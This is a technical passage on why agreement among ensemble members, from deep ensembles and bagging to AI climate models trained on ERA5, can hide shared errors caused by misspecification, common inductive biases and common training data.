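Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate the two gaps in the straight-line example. They write $f^*$ for the best possible predictor, $h^*$ for the best predictor in the class and $\hat h$ for the one the learner produces. *Approximation uncertainty* is uncertainty about how far $\hat h$ is from $h^*$, and it falls as data accumulate. *Model uncertainty* comes from the choice of class and concerns the gap between $h^*$ and $f^*$. Both count as epistemic. The names are easy to confuse because the approximation error belongs to model uncertainty, not approximation uncertainty.

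At $x = 3$, the posterior standard deviation of 0.11 or 0.011 measures approximation uncertainty. The error of 6.17 is the gap that model uncertainty refers to, and the posterior does not estimate it. Kato and colleagues note that an ensemble's spread also leaves out misspecification, because all the members come from one model class. They add that researchers disagree about whether "epistemic uncertainty" should include misspecification, which makes published estimates hard to compare.

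### Widening the posterior

Under misspecification, the posterior can also be wrong about approximation uncertainty. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that Bayesian credible sets are then not valid confidence sets. A 95% credible interval need not contain even the best value in the class in 95% of repeated experiments. The discrepancy is small in the straight-line example. Over many repeats of the experiment with 100 measurements, the fitted value at $x = 3$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.11.

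Jewson (2026) reviews attempts to repair this in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* and calls the field new and fast-moving. He notes that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally not the effect of a misspecified model. One common repair raises the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, which widens the posterior roughly as if there were only $wn$ examples. Researchers often choose $w$ so that the intervals have the right coverage for the best model in the class. For the straight line, this would widen 0.11 to 0.12.

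Widening the posterior enough to cover the error at $x = 3$ would make it useless elsewhere. To raise the standard deviation at $x = 3$ to 6.17, the 10,000 measurements together would have to count for about 0.03 of a single measurement. The standard deviation at $x = 0.5$ would then be 0.71, although the line is wrong by only 0.08 there.

Other methods in Jewson's review replace the likelihood with a different loss, often to make the result less sensitive to outliers. This changes which model in the class the method selects, but that model is still a straight line. Even the tangent to the curve at $x = 1$, which is $2x - 1$, predicts only 5 at $x = 3$.

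Van Oosten and Wang propose a safeguard that includes distributions outside the class. It considers every distribution whose divergence from some model in the class is at most $\epsilon$, and judges a decision by its worst result over all of them. If $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the divergence between the truth and the best model, then (under a continuity condition) the decision maker will not underestimate the risk in the limit of unlimited data. Choosing a large enough $\epsilon$ requires knowing how wrong the class is. In the straight-line example, the divergence averages about 0.3 bits over the training range but is about 1,760 bits at $x = 3$, so an $\epsilon$ based on the training average would give almost no protection there.

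### Does a richer class solve the problem?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend very flexible classes by arguing that $h^*$ is then so close to $f^*$ that model uncertainty essentially disappears. Approximation uncertainty remains, and it tends to be high when data are sparse. A richer class can also produce disagreement where there was none, as adding the tilted rectangles did.

The defence works well on the curve because a class that contains all quadratics contains the true function. The table compares three classes using the same approximation as before.

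| Class | Error of the best model at $x = 3$ | Posterior standard deviation, $n = 100$ | Posterior standard deviation, $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 6.17 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Quadratics | 0 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Cubics | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |

With quadratics or cubics, the posterior standard deviation is a fair guide to the actual error, but disagreement at $x = 3$ grows about tenfold with each added power. Kato and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which a larger class is more likely to contain the truth but its best model is harder to find. They also doubt that this trade-off is resolved by the theorem that a large enough neural network can represent practically any function. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, which may need an impractically large number of units.

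Members can also agree on a wrong answer even if training works perfectly. Suppose the true curve follows $x^2$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays flat at 1. Training data between 0 and 1 have the same distribution as before, so the quadratics still settle on $x^2$. After 10,000 examples they predict 9 at $x = 3$, with a standard deviation of 0.083, but the true value there is now 1. This case is worse than the straight line in one respect, because the best quadratic fits the training range perfectly, so the residuals don't reveal the error.

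A class that contains both curves is correctly specified whichever is true. But, as with the two germination rules, both curves fit the training data equally well, and Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that the posterior then cannot distinguish them. The two curves keep their relative prior weights, however much data arrives from that range. Once the data have ruled out everything else, the disagreement at $x = 3$ depends only on the prior. If the prior favours the continuing curve by 99 to 1, five random draws from the posterior will then all predict 9 in 95% of cases.

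Such a prior may be justified. *JUCAL* notes that someone who knows that the underlying relationship is linear may be right to extrapolate with high confidence in some directions. That confidence is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's defence likewise depends on other assumptions, such as a stable process behind the data. For example, repeated tosses of a coin reveal its bias, but not the bias of a different coin that later replaces it.

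In a deep ensemble, the architecture and training procedure, rather than an explicit prior, determine which continuation of a curve each member learns. They can lead every member to the same wrong continuation even when the model class contains the correct one.

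## How shared inductive biases produce shared errors

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it select one function over others that fit the data equally well. The members of a deep ensemble have almost identical inductive biases, so they tend to make the same predictions where training data is missing. If those predictions are wrong, the members share the error.

### What a new seed changes

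A new seed changes only the starting weights and the order of the examples. The members therefore share the architecture, objective, data, length of training and optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights). They also share the regularization, meaning all the measures that keep the fitted function simple, such as stopping training early or weight decay (shrinking all the weights slightly at each step).

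These fixed choices matter little where data are plentiful, because any function that fits the data poorly has a high loss, but they can determine the prediction where data are sparse. In the earlier example, the curve follows $x^2$ up to $x = 1$, and there are no training data beyond it. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line after its last bend.

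Suppose five members fit the training range well, have slopes between 1.8 and 2 at its upper end, $x = 1$, and continue in straight lines from there. At $x = 3$, they predict between 4.6 and 5. The true value is 9 if the curve continues and 1 if it levels off, so every member is wrong by about 4 in either case, although no two differ by more than 0.4. A large enough ReLU network could approximate either continuation closely, but adding the necessary bends outside the training range would not lower the training loss.

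### From a common preference to a common error

A linear model is simple enough to trace every step. Suppose five models predict a plant's height in centimetres from its daily hours of light and the grams of salt in its soil:

$$\text{height} = w_L \times \text{light} + w_S \times \text{salt}.$$

The true weights are 2 and −5, so the class contains the truth. However, every training plant grew in soil without salt.

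Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the corresponding input. The salt input is always zero during training, so $w_S$ keeps its starting value. Starting weights are usually small random numbers centred on zero, here with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training brings $w_L$ to 2 in every member. For a plant with 6 hours of light and 1 gram of salt, the members predict about 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. The true height is 7 cm, so the predictions are off by about 5 cm, or 50 times the standard deviation.

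Weight decay nearly removes this small disagreement. If each training step also shrinks the weights by 0.1%, then after 5,000 steps $w_S$ is down to 0.7% of its starting value, and the standard deviation is 0.0007. All the members now predict that salt has almost no effect.

This is an example of *simplicity bias*, the tendency to learn the simplest function that fits the data. The bias is usually helpful, because many inputs are irrelevant and a flexible learner with no inductive bias could not generalize. But all five members share this bias, so their agreement is no evidence that the simplest function is correct here.

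*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves more generally that if the training objective determines the predictor, as it does here with weight decay, disagreement goes to zero as training continues, but the uncertainty about the truth is unchanged. Without weight decay, disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights. If their standard deviation had been 5, the ensemble's disagreement would have given a sensible warning about the salty soil, but choosing that number requires some idea of how much salt could matter.

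### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, distinguish five reasons, apart from noise in the outcome, why a prediction can be wrong.

| Source | Meaning | Does a deep ensemble's disagreement measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Gap between the truth and the best model in the class | No |
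| Estimation bias | Gap between the best model and what training finds on average | No |
| Data uncertainty | Variation between possible training sets | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Variation between seeds | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | Difference between training and test conditions | Only if it drives the members apart |

The plant example combines estimation bias with distributional uncertainty, since no training plant grew in salty soil.

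The bias-variance formula shows how these sources add up. For squared error at one input, let $f$ be the true average outcome, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, $\hat f$ the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar f$ the average prediction over all possible training sets and seeds. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f - \bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

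The bias covers approximation error and estimation bias, and the variance covers data and procedural uncertainty. Suppose the true average is 10, the noise variance is 1 and the average network predicts 7. If training sets contribute 0.5 to the variance and seeds contribute 0.25, the expected squared error is $1 + 9 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 10.75$. A large deep ensemble's disagreement would be about 0.25, the contribution from seeds.

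Jiménez and colleagues point out that regularization, one cause of estimation bias, also reduces variance. For example, shrinking every prediction to 70% of its original value would roughly halve the variance, so the models would disagree less. If the predictions were previously right on average, it would also give them a shared bias of 30%.

Much of the missing error reappears as noise. In many deep ensembles, each member also outputs a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and training minimizes the average of

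$$\frac{(y - \hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat\sigma^2.$$

For a given $\hat f$, this is smallest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the average squared residual, $\sigma^2 + (f - \hat f)^2$. (The paper's appendix gives this formula, but the main text counts the noise twice.) In the numerical example, a typical member's estimated noise variance would be about 10 instead of 1. The straight line fitted to a curve had the same problem, but here it arises even though the class contains the true function.

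### A test with a known truth

To check this, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a known curve,

$$f(x) = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x + 0.16)^3}\right),$$

with noise of standard deviation $x^2$. The curve passes through more than seven full waves between 0 and 0.4, where there is almost no noise, and then declines smoothly as the noise increases. Their distribution of inputs puts only about 18% of the examples below 0.4, so a training set of 100 has two or three points per wave.

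Each member of the deep ensemble had four hidden layers of 100 units. The members missed the true curve on the left, but the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low and its estimate of noise was far too high. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to regularization, though with 100 examples the shortage of data is probably just as important.

They ran the same test on other methods and found that the bias was often larger than the reported epistemic uncertainty. Their table exaggerates this by comparing a bias with a variance, which is in squared units. The table below uses the square root of the variance instead. All the figures are averages over the test inputs.

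| Method | Spread, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Spread, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bagging | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The deep ensemble's bias was 1.6 to 1.8 times its spread. The difference among the waves was probably larger, since most test inputs came from the easier part of the curve. The last two methods, which approximate a Bayesian posterior, had the opposite problem, with spreads roughly 5 to 15 times their bias. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these large spreads to a failure to learn the data. Across the five methods, spread did not reliably indicate bias.

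To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks, using ten seeds on each of 20 fresh datasets. With 100 examples, the variance was 0.041, compared with 0.007 for the deep ensemble. They attribute the gap to data uncertainty, which the ensemble leaves out. Data uncertainty cannot fully explain the gap, because they also find that seeds contribute more to the variance than datasets do at almost every input.

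The evidence from real data is weaker. In a test on New York taxi journeys, the deep ensemble's average noise estimate was only 0.0004 above a reference value of about 0.12. But the reference came from five similar networks trained on 100 times as much data, so any bias that persisted in them would not show up in this comparison.

### Is a complete estimate possible?

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty is "fundamentally unattainable" because these methods have no access to the true distribution of outcomes. The earlier argument from two possible truths supports this conclusion for any calculation based only on the members' predictions.

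However, new outcomes can supply some of the missing information. At $x = 0.2$ on the synthetic curve, the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, so repeated measurements would lie close together. A network that had fit a flat line through the waves would predict a standard deviation of about 0.7. A few repeated measurements would show that most of this predicted spread came from the network's error in fitting the curve.

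When nobody can repeat a measurement, another option is to train a second model to predict errors, as suggested for the straight line. Jiménez and colleagues describe such methods as robust to model bias, and they recommend assessing bias separately through held-out validation or expert knowledge. But the second model has its own inductive biases and has nothing to learn from where there are no labels, so Jiménez and colleagues' conclusion still holds for inputs unlike any labelled example.

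They also advise users to treat reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound. This advice suits deep ensembles better than the two Bayesian approximations in the table, whose spread was far larger than their bias.

### Wider networks disagree less

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that mutual information, a measure of disagreement, fell as the networks became wider. One might expect the opposite, because larger networks can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, disagreement was unexpectedly low for wide networks with little training data. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "hole".

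Fellaji and Pennerath then used disagreement to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes the networks had learned. In the hole, this worked worse than chance, so the members tended to agree more on the house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Wider networks were also more accurate, which might justify some fall in disagreement, but not greater agreement on the unfamiliar pictures. They leave the cause open.

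*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes that a wide network already averages many smaller models inside itself. If single networks' predictions have variance $v$, the averages of separate groups of $M$ independent networks have variance $v/M$. With groups of 64, the standard deviation between averages is an eighth of that between single networks. Kirsch demonstrated the effect on a noisy sine curve with four training points, where disagreement between groups shrank even far from the data. If wide networks resemble such groups, the averaging inside each network removes most of the differences between their predictions but leaves any error that the smaller models share.

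Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment and again found that disagreement fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed stable. Yet the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling pictures of clothing from digits. Disagreement was still useful for ranking inputs, but its level had dropped, so an alarm threshold chosen for narrow networks could fail on wide ones.

To test the explanation, Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network without retraining its weights. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the extraction method selected for sub-networks that differed, so the result does not show that the wide network's output is an average of them. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

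*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a mathematical parallel for simplified models with fixed random features and trained output weights. When these models have more features than they need to fit the data, averaging infinitely many of them gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

Lower disagreement in larger models is less worrying if their shared error falls even faster. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) report this pattern in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They divide a language model's avoidable loss into a visible part, which combining the ensemble's members removes, and an invisible part, which remains. For one family of models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters reduce the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%, so disagreement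 accounts for a growing share of the avoidable loss. However, the size of the invisible part depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody can measure directly. Both figures are also averages, which could hide large shared errors on particular inputs.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested a way to build an ensemble with less compute, in which members branch off from one partly trained model and then train on the data in different orders. These members share part of their training history as well as their design, and those that branched later disagreed less.

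### Disagreement on shifted data

Disagreement usually rises on unfamiliar data, which is a large part of its appeal as a warning. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested how much it adds to a single network's own confidence. They trained 13 ensembles of five image classifiers each and compared familiar images with shifted ones, such as blurred photographs or pictures from another source. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images. But the difference nearly disappeared when they compared images on which the individual members were equally unsure, so disagreement had risen mainly because each member had become less confident.

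Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same images. Disagreement thus seemed to mark inputs on which a larger model would do better. Their results do not show that ensembles are worse than their members, and their shifted images still contained the same classes of object. But if every member is confidently wrong in the same way, neither disagreement nor the members' confidence reveals the error.

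*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a collapse of epistemic uncertainty as common when model capacity grows. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) also finds this collapse at standard model sizes in graph neural networks, which combine information from connected points, such as neighbouring traffic sensors. Ensemble members agreed even on shifted data, where errors grew, and ensembling improved the log loss by less than 3%. The paper links the low disagreement to smoothing, an effect of the architecture that every member shares.

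In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks to imitate engineering simulations of airflow around fastback cars. Even on new fastbacks, errors were typically about three times the spread of the five predictions. On estate cars, the error in predicted pressure was 35% higher than on fastbacks, but the spread was only 11% higher. Rescaling the spread using held-out fastbacks largely corrected its average size for both body styles, but could not make it increase as much as the error did from fastbacks to estate cars.

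Tangsali and colleagues warn that highly correlated members can produce a narrow spread around a shared error, but they do not report the error correlation. Their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. On fastbacks, the relative pressure error was 0.231 for one member and 0.208 for the average of all five, so averaging removed about 19% of the squared error. It would have removed 80% if the members' errors had been independent. If that one member was typical, about three quarters of its squared error was common to all five. The simulations always give the same result for the same car, so none of this shared error was noise. But the members shared both their training cars and their architecture, and we cannot tell from these figures how much of the error came from each.

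## How shared training data produces shared errors

Networks with different designs can also share errors if they learn from the same data. Suppose five teams each design their own network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and all five networks are trained on the same 1,000 labelled photographs. A systematic fault in that collection will affect all five.

### Wrong labels and missing cases

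Random labelling mistakes usually do limited harm. If a labeller gets 10% of the labels wrong at random, a species with 100 photographs still has about 90 correct labels, and most networks will learn the right answer for it. If the labeller's only mistakes instead come from a guidebook that lists one poisonous species as edible, all 100 photographs of that species have the wrong label. The labels are still 90% correct overall, but all five networks learn that the species is safe to eat. Better networks would learn this error more reliably and agree on it more closely.

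Gaps in the data produce shared errors less predictably than wrong labels do. Suppose the labels are right but the collection contains no death caps, a deadly species. The photographs then don't determine what a network predicts for a death cap, so the prediction depends on the network's inductive bias. If the networks all rely on overall shape and the mushrooms in the collection with the most similar shape are edible, they will probably all classify the death cap as edible. If they rely on different features, they may disagree, which would be a useful warning.

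### Why resampling keeps the faults of the source

In bagging, each member trains on a random resample of the data, called a bootstrap sample. With the faulty guidebook, a bootstrap sample of 1,000 photographs contains about 100 that show the mislabelled species, give or take 20. All of these have the wrong label, so every member learns the same error.

For members that share a training procedure, let $\hat f_m(x)$ be the prediction of member $m$, $f(x)$ the truth, and $\bar f_Q(x)$ the average prediction over many independent datasets from the same source $Q$. Then

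$$\hat f_m(x) - f(x) = \underbrace{\hat f_m(x) - \bar f_Q(x)}_{\text{sampling and seed noise}} + \underbrace{\bar f_Q(x) - f(x)}_{\text{bias of source and learner}}.$$

The bias is the same for every member, so it cancels when we subtract one member's prediction from another's. Bootstrap samples approximate the variation between datasets drawn from $Q$, which is part of the noise. Collecting ten times as many photographs with the same guidebook would reduce that noise but not the bias.

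Resampling helps with rare cases. If the collection contains a single photograph of a death cap, each bootstrap sample has about a 63% chance of including it. In a bagged ensemble of five, there is an 89% chance that some but not all members are trained on the photograph, which may make them disagree about death caps. But if the collection contains no photographs of death caps, no bootstrap sample will contain one either.

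Cross-validation has the same limit. It divides the data into parts called folds, say five, and trains five networks. Each network is trained on four folds and tested on the remaining one. Each fold contains about 20 photographs of the mislabelled species. The networks classify these mushrooms as edible, which matches the labels, so the test counts the answers as correct. If the networks make no other mistakes, cross-validation gives an error rate of zero, although they misclassify 10% of the photographs. No fold contains death caps, so the test gives no information about them.

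### When a misleading cue raises disagreement

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model. Suppose the photographers placed every poisonous mushroom on a blue tray. A network could classify the whole collection by tray colour, and simplicity bias makes this likely. If someone later photographs an edible mushroom on a blue tray, every network that relies on the tray will classify it as poisonous. What these networks will do in a forest, where there are no trays, is less obvious.

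In a similar test, Wimmer and colleagues grouped 10,000 handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and added a cue to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. The cue was either a colour for the whole picture (red, green or blue, depending on the class) or a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on zeros, which had no cue and did not appear in the training data.

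When 95% or 100% of the training pictures had the colour cue, disagreement on the zeros came close to its maximum, with the three networks confidently choosing three different classes. Wimmer and colleagues say this happened on most of the test pictures, but their plots cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, which may exaggerate the effect. If three networks each picked a class at random with full confidence, all three would differ on two ninths of the pictures, enough to fill the plotted fifth. Still, ensembles trained without a cue rarely reached full disagreement even among their least confident predictions, so the colour cue did increase disagreement.

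The pixel cue had a weaker effect than the colour cue, with none visible when only half the training pictures contained the pixel. When all of them did, the networks disagreed at first but agreed again later in training. A zero belongs to none of the three classes, so the three networks shared an error whenever they all confidently assigned a zero to the same class. With five networks, the colour cue still produced strong disagreement, and the pixel cue produced less.

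The networks' accuracy on ordinary digits without a cue shows how much they had come to rely on it. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Cue in training | Share of training pictures with it | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% |
| Colour | 50% | 95% |
| Colour | 95% | 67% |
| Colour | 100% | 41% |
| Pixel | 50% | 87% |
| Pixel | 95% | 67% |
| Pixel | 100% | 68% |

A simplified classifier suggests why a missing cue can cause disagreement. Suppose each member of the ensemble scores the three classes by the amounts of red, green and blue in the picture. For a red picture, every member gives the class 1–3 the highest score. A grey picture has equal amounts of each colour, so the scores nearly tie, and the answer depends on small differences left over from each member's random starting weights. As with the salt in the plant example, training has not determined the prediction.

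Whether ensemble disagreement reveals a shortcut depends partly on the new input. If the misleading cue is present, members that rely on it will agree on the wrong answer. If the cue is absent, they will disagree when chance differences between them decide the prediction, but agree when a shared inductive bias decides it. If the training data contains several shortcuts, different members may learn different ones, and they will disagree on inputs where those shortcuts lead to different answers.

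Wimmer and colleagues accept that all members can settle on the same shortcut without conflict. They do not establish why this seems to have happened with the pixel. The networks' accuracy on ordinary digits rose from 56% to 68% late in training, so they may have begun to use the digits' shapes. But the later figure has a standard error of 11 points, so the rise could be chance.

### A common pretrained base

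Many teams start from a pretrained network, or base, that someone else has already trained on a large collection. The base turns a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and each team trains its own final layer $g_m$ to turn these numbers into a prediction, $g_m(\phi(x))$. Suppose the base ignores slight differences in colour, so that a yellow edible mushroom $x$ and a green poisonous one $x'$ give the same numbers. Then

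$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_m(\phi(x)) = g_m(\phi(x')) \ \text{for every } m.$$

If the networks have learned to classify the yellow mushroom as edible, they will all classify the green one as edible too, however different their final layers are. The teams could also retrain the base (fine-tuning), which might restore the distinction, but training won't reward the networks for telling the two apart if the photographs include no green mushrooms. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, can likewise all fail to distinguish the same inputs when they start from one pretrained model.

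### Climate models trained on one record

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an experiment that varies model design while keeping the training data the same. It compares eight AI climate models from six groups, with designs ranging from transformers and convolutional networks to hybrids of machine learning and physics. All were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, and the protocol limited the training data to 1979–2014 (one model used data up to mid-2016). Each model then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, with historical sea-surface temperatures as input.

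*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much five of these AI models differ from one another and how much five physics-based models do. It leaves out two AI models with unrealistically low variability and one that was a coarser version of another. The table gives the variance between the models' monthly simulations.

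| Quantity | Physics-based, 1979–2014 | AI, 1979–2014 | AI, 2015–2024 | AI, seas 2 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over land (K²) | 2.18 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| Moisture in the lower atmosphere (mm²) | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level (m²) | 428 | 296 | 298 | 373 |

For temperature, the AI models' variance is about a third of the physics-based models'. Landsberg and colleagues suggest this is because every AI model learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. When they smoothed the simulations over twelve months, which removes the seasonal cycle, the relative gap was smaller.

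Part of this agreement among the AI models comes from their accuracy, since models that are all nearly right must also be close to each other. Their average temperature errors against ERA5 in the training period range only from 0.47 K too cold to 0.16 K too warm. The physics-based models range from 0.86 K too cold to 2.82 K too warm, and their spread is too wide compared with ERA5. But the comparison favours the AI models, because ERA5 is both their training data and the standard for judging them. Even by that standard, their spread is slightly too narrow.

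Models trained on ERA5 can all learn the same errors from it. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends, but they still treat it as the truth, for consistency with the training data. A model that copies an error from ERA5 is therefore scored as accurate. Most of the AI models, however, failed to reproduce ERA5's rainfall trend over the tropical Pacific, and the comparison counts this as an error even though ERA5's rainfall trends do not fully match those in observational records.

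The decade after the training period gives clearer evidence of a shared error. Between 2015 and 2024, all seven AI models for which Landsberg and colleagues list errors were too cold on average, and all seven put the 500 hPa level too low. (This is the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, and it drops when the air below is colder.)

| Average over seven AI models | 1979–2014 | 2015–2024 |
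|---|---|---|
| Temperature error | −0.02 K | −0.45 K |
| Standard deviation between models | 0.23 K | 0.39 K |
| Height error | −1.5 m | −8.2 m |
| Standard deviation between models | 3.1 m | 2.6 m |

The temperature spread rose along with the error, so it gave some warning. For height, the average error grew more than fivefold while the models' disagreement fell slightly. The variances in the earlier table barely changed between the two periods. Those variances could not have revealed a constant cold error anyway, because Landsberg and colleagues subtracted each model's own average before comparing the models. The team also checked the variances by resampling months and leaving out one model at a time, and the 1979–2014 temperature figure stayed between 0.64 and 0.82 K². This is a sensible test of the figure's stability, but it has the same limit as bagging, because every resampled month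 comes from models trained on ERA5.

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found a cold error in two AI weather models, NVIDIA's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu. Their nine-day forecasts of land temperature for the northern winters of 2020–2025 were too cold by 0.45 K and 0.07 K, respectively. In the hottest tenth of the forecasts, the errors were 0.91 K and 0.34 K, while the coldest tenth showed almost no cold error. The error probably arises because recent warm conditions are rare or absent in the training data, which contained two to three times as many examples of today's cold extremes as of today's hot ones.

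The organizers of AIMIP may have made the problem worse by not allowing carbon dioxide as an input. They excluded it because its steady rise can act as a clock, letting a model memorize when events such as major El Niños happened. Henn and colleagues think the exclusion is probably why one model, ACE2.1-ERA5, underestimates the warming trend, which a similar version with carbon dioxide had captured. But including carbon dioxide does not fully solve the problem. Landsberg and Barnes tested ACE2, an earlier version that did use it, on the years 1996–2010, which its developers had left out of training, and it was still 0.35 K too cold over land in winter. All three models they tested produced temperatures resembling those of 15 to 20 years earlier.

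When the sea surface is 2 K warmer everywhere, the AI models' temperature variance nearly doubles to 1.42 K², so disagreement does rise in unfamiliar conditions. The uncertainty range for this estimate, 0.78 to 1.70 K², overlaps slightly with the range for 1979–2014. The models also share errors. Landsberg and colleagues report that the models' temperature response is muted and that they fail to reproduce the extra warming expected over land.

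These errors are widespread but not universal. According to Henn and colleagues, two of the seven designs come fairly close to a physics-based model, warming more over land than over sea. Two others warm without the extra warming over land, and the remaining three warm too little over the oceans and even cool over land. The spread alone would show that the models disagree, but not that most of them warm too little. No one has observed a world with uniformly warmer seas, so physics-based models have to be the standard. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, therefore treats good historical performance as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an AI model.

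ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen, the two models that warm evenly, are also an example of models with a common base. ArchesWeatherGen adds a learned random correction to the output of ArchesWeather. Their average height errors for 2015–2024 are −4.3 and −5.5 m, while the other five models are off by 7.4 to 11.3 m. The similarity in their errors may not come from the common base alone, since the two models also have the same network architecture and data preparation.

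### Shared code among physics-based models

Physics-based climate models can also share errors, although they are not trained on a single dataset. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, find that most models are closely tied to their predecessors and that some exchange ideas and code with other models. They argue that this dependence largely goes unnoticed. Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, report that this dependence was more pronounced in the international comparison CMIP6 than in its predecessor, CMIP5.

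Models can also omit the same process. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the nitrogen cycle on land, which many models left out until recently. A shortage of nitrogen could limit plant growth as carbon dioxide rises, so models without the cycle may overestimate how much carbon the land will absorb. Williamson and colleagues also warn that modelling groups might adjust their models, even unconsciously, to stay within a consensus range. This would shrink the spread whether or not the consensus was right, though they had not seen it happen.

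Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, calculate how much such dependence matters. They treat the models' predictions as draws from the distribution of possible future temperatures, with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. If that distribution has variance $\sigma^2$, one can think of each prediction as the sum of a part common to all models, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and an individual part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The differences between the models reveal only the individual part. If $s^2$ is the variance among the models, the estimate of the full variance is therefore

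$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{s^2}{1 - \rho}.$$

If the variance among the models is 1 K², the full variance would be 2 K² for a correlation of 0.5, 4 K² for 0.75 and 100 K² for 0.99. Jewson and Hawkins admit that they have no idea which correlation is right and that even 0.99 is possible. They add that shared defects give no particular reason to expect the models to be too warm or too cold, so the conclusion that temperatures will rise still stands.

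Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, make a similar correction by multiplying the models' spread by a factor $\kappa$ of at least 1. Setting $\kappa = 1$ treats the Earth as if it were another climate model, and a larger value allows for errors common to all the models. They consider estimating the shared error directly from past observations, but this would require an extremely long record because the gap between the models and the Earth changes slowly.

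Jewson and Hawkins likewise conclude that the only way to estimate the correlation is to compare predictions with outcomes that were not used to build the models. They propose tuning each model on data up to 1980, then up to 1985 and so on, and checking its forecasts against what happened up to 2010. For forecasts 15 years ahead, this would give only four test cases.

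## How often models fail together, and when disagreement still predicts error

Jewson and Hawkins's correction for correlated climate models follows from a general rule about averages. The same rule determines how much error remains no matter how many members a set has. It does not give the correlation itself, but researchers have measured how often failures coincide in computer programs and, more recently, in language models.

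### What correlation does to the spread and the average

Suppose each of $M$ members makes an error with mean zero and variance $V$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. If $r$ is not negative, each error splits into a common part and an individual part, as with the climate models, and the expected spread is $(1-r)V$. (This assumes that the variance formula divides by $M-1$. Dividing by $M$, as in the earlier sections, gives a slightly smaller value.) Averaging has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the individual parts and leaves the common part:

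$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = rV + \frac{(1-r)V}{M}.$$

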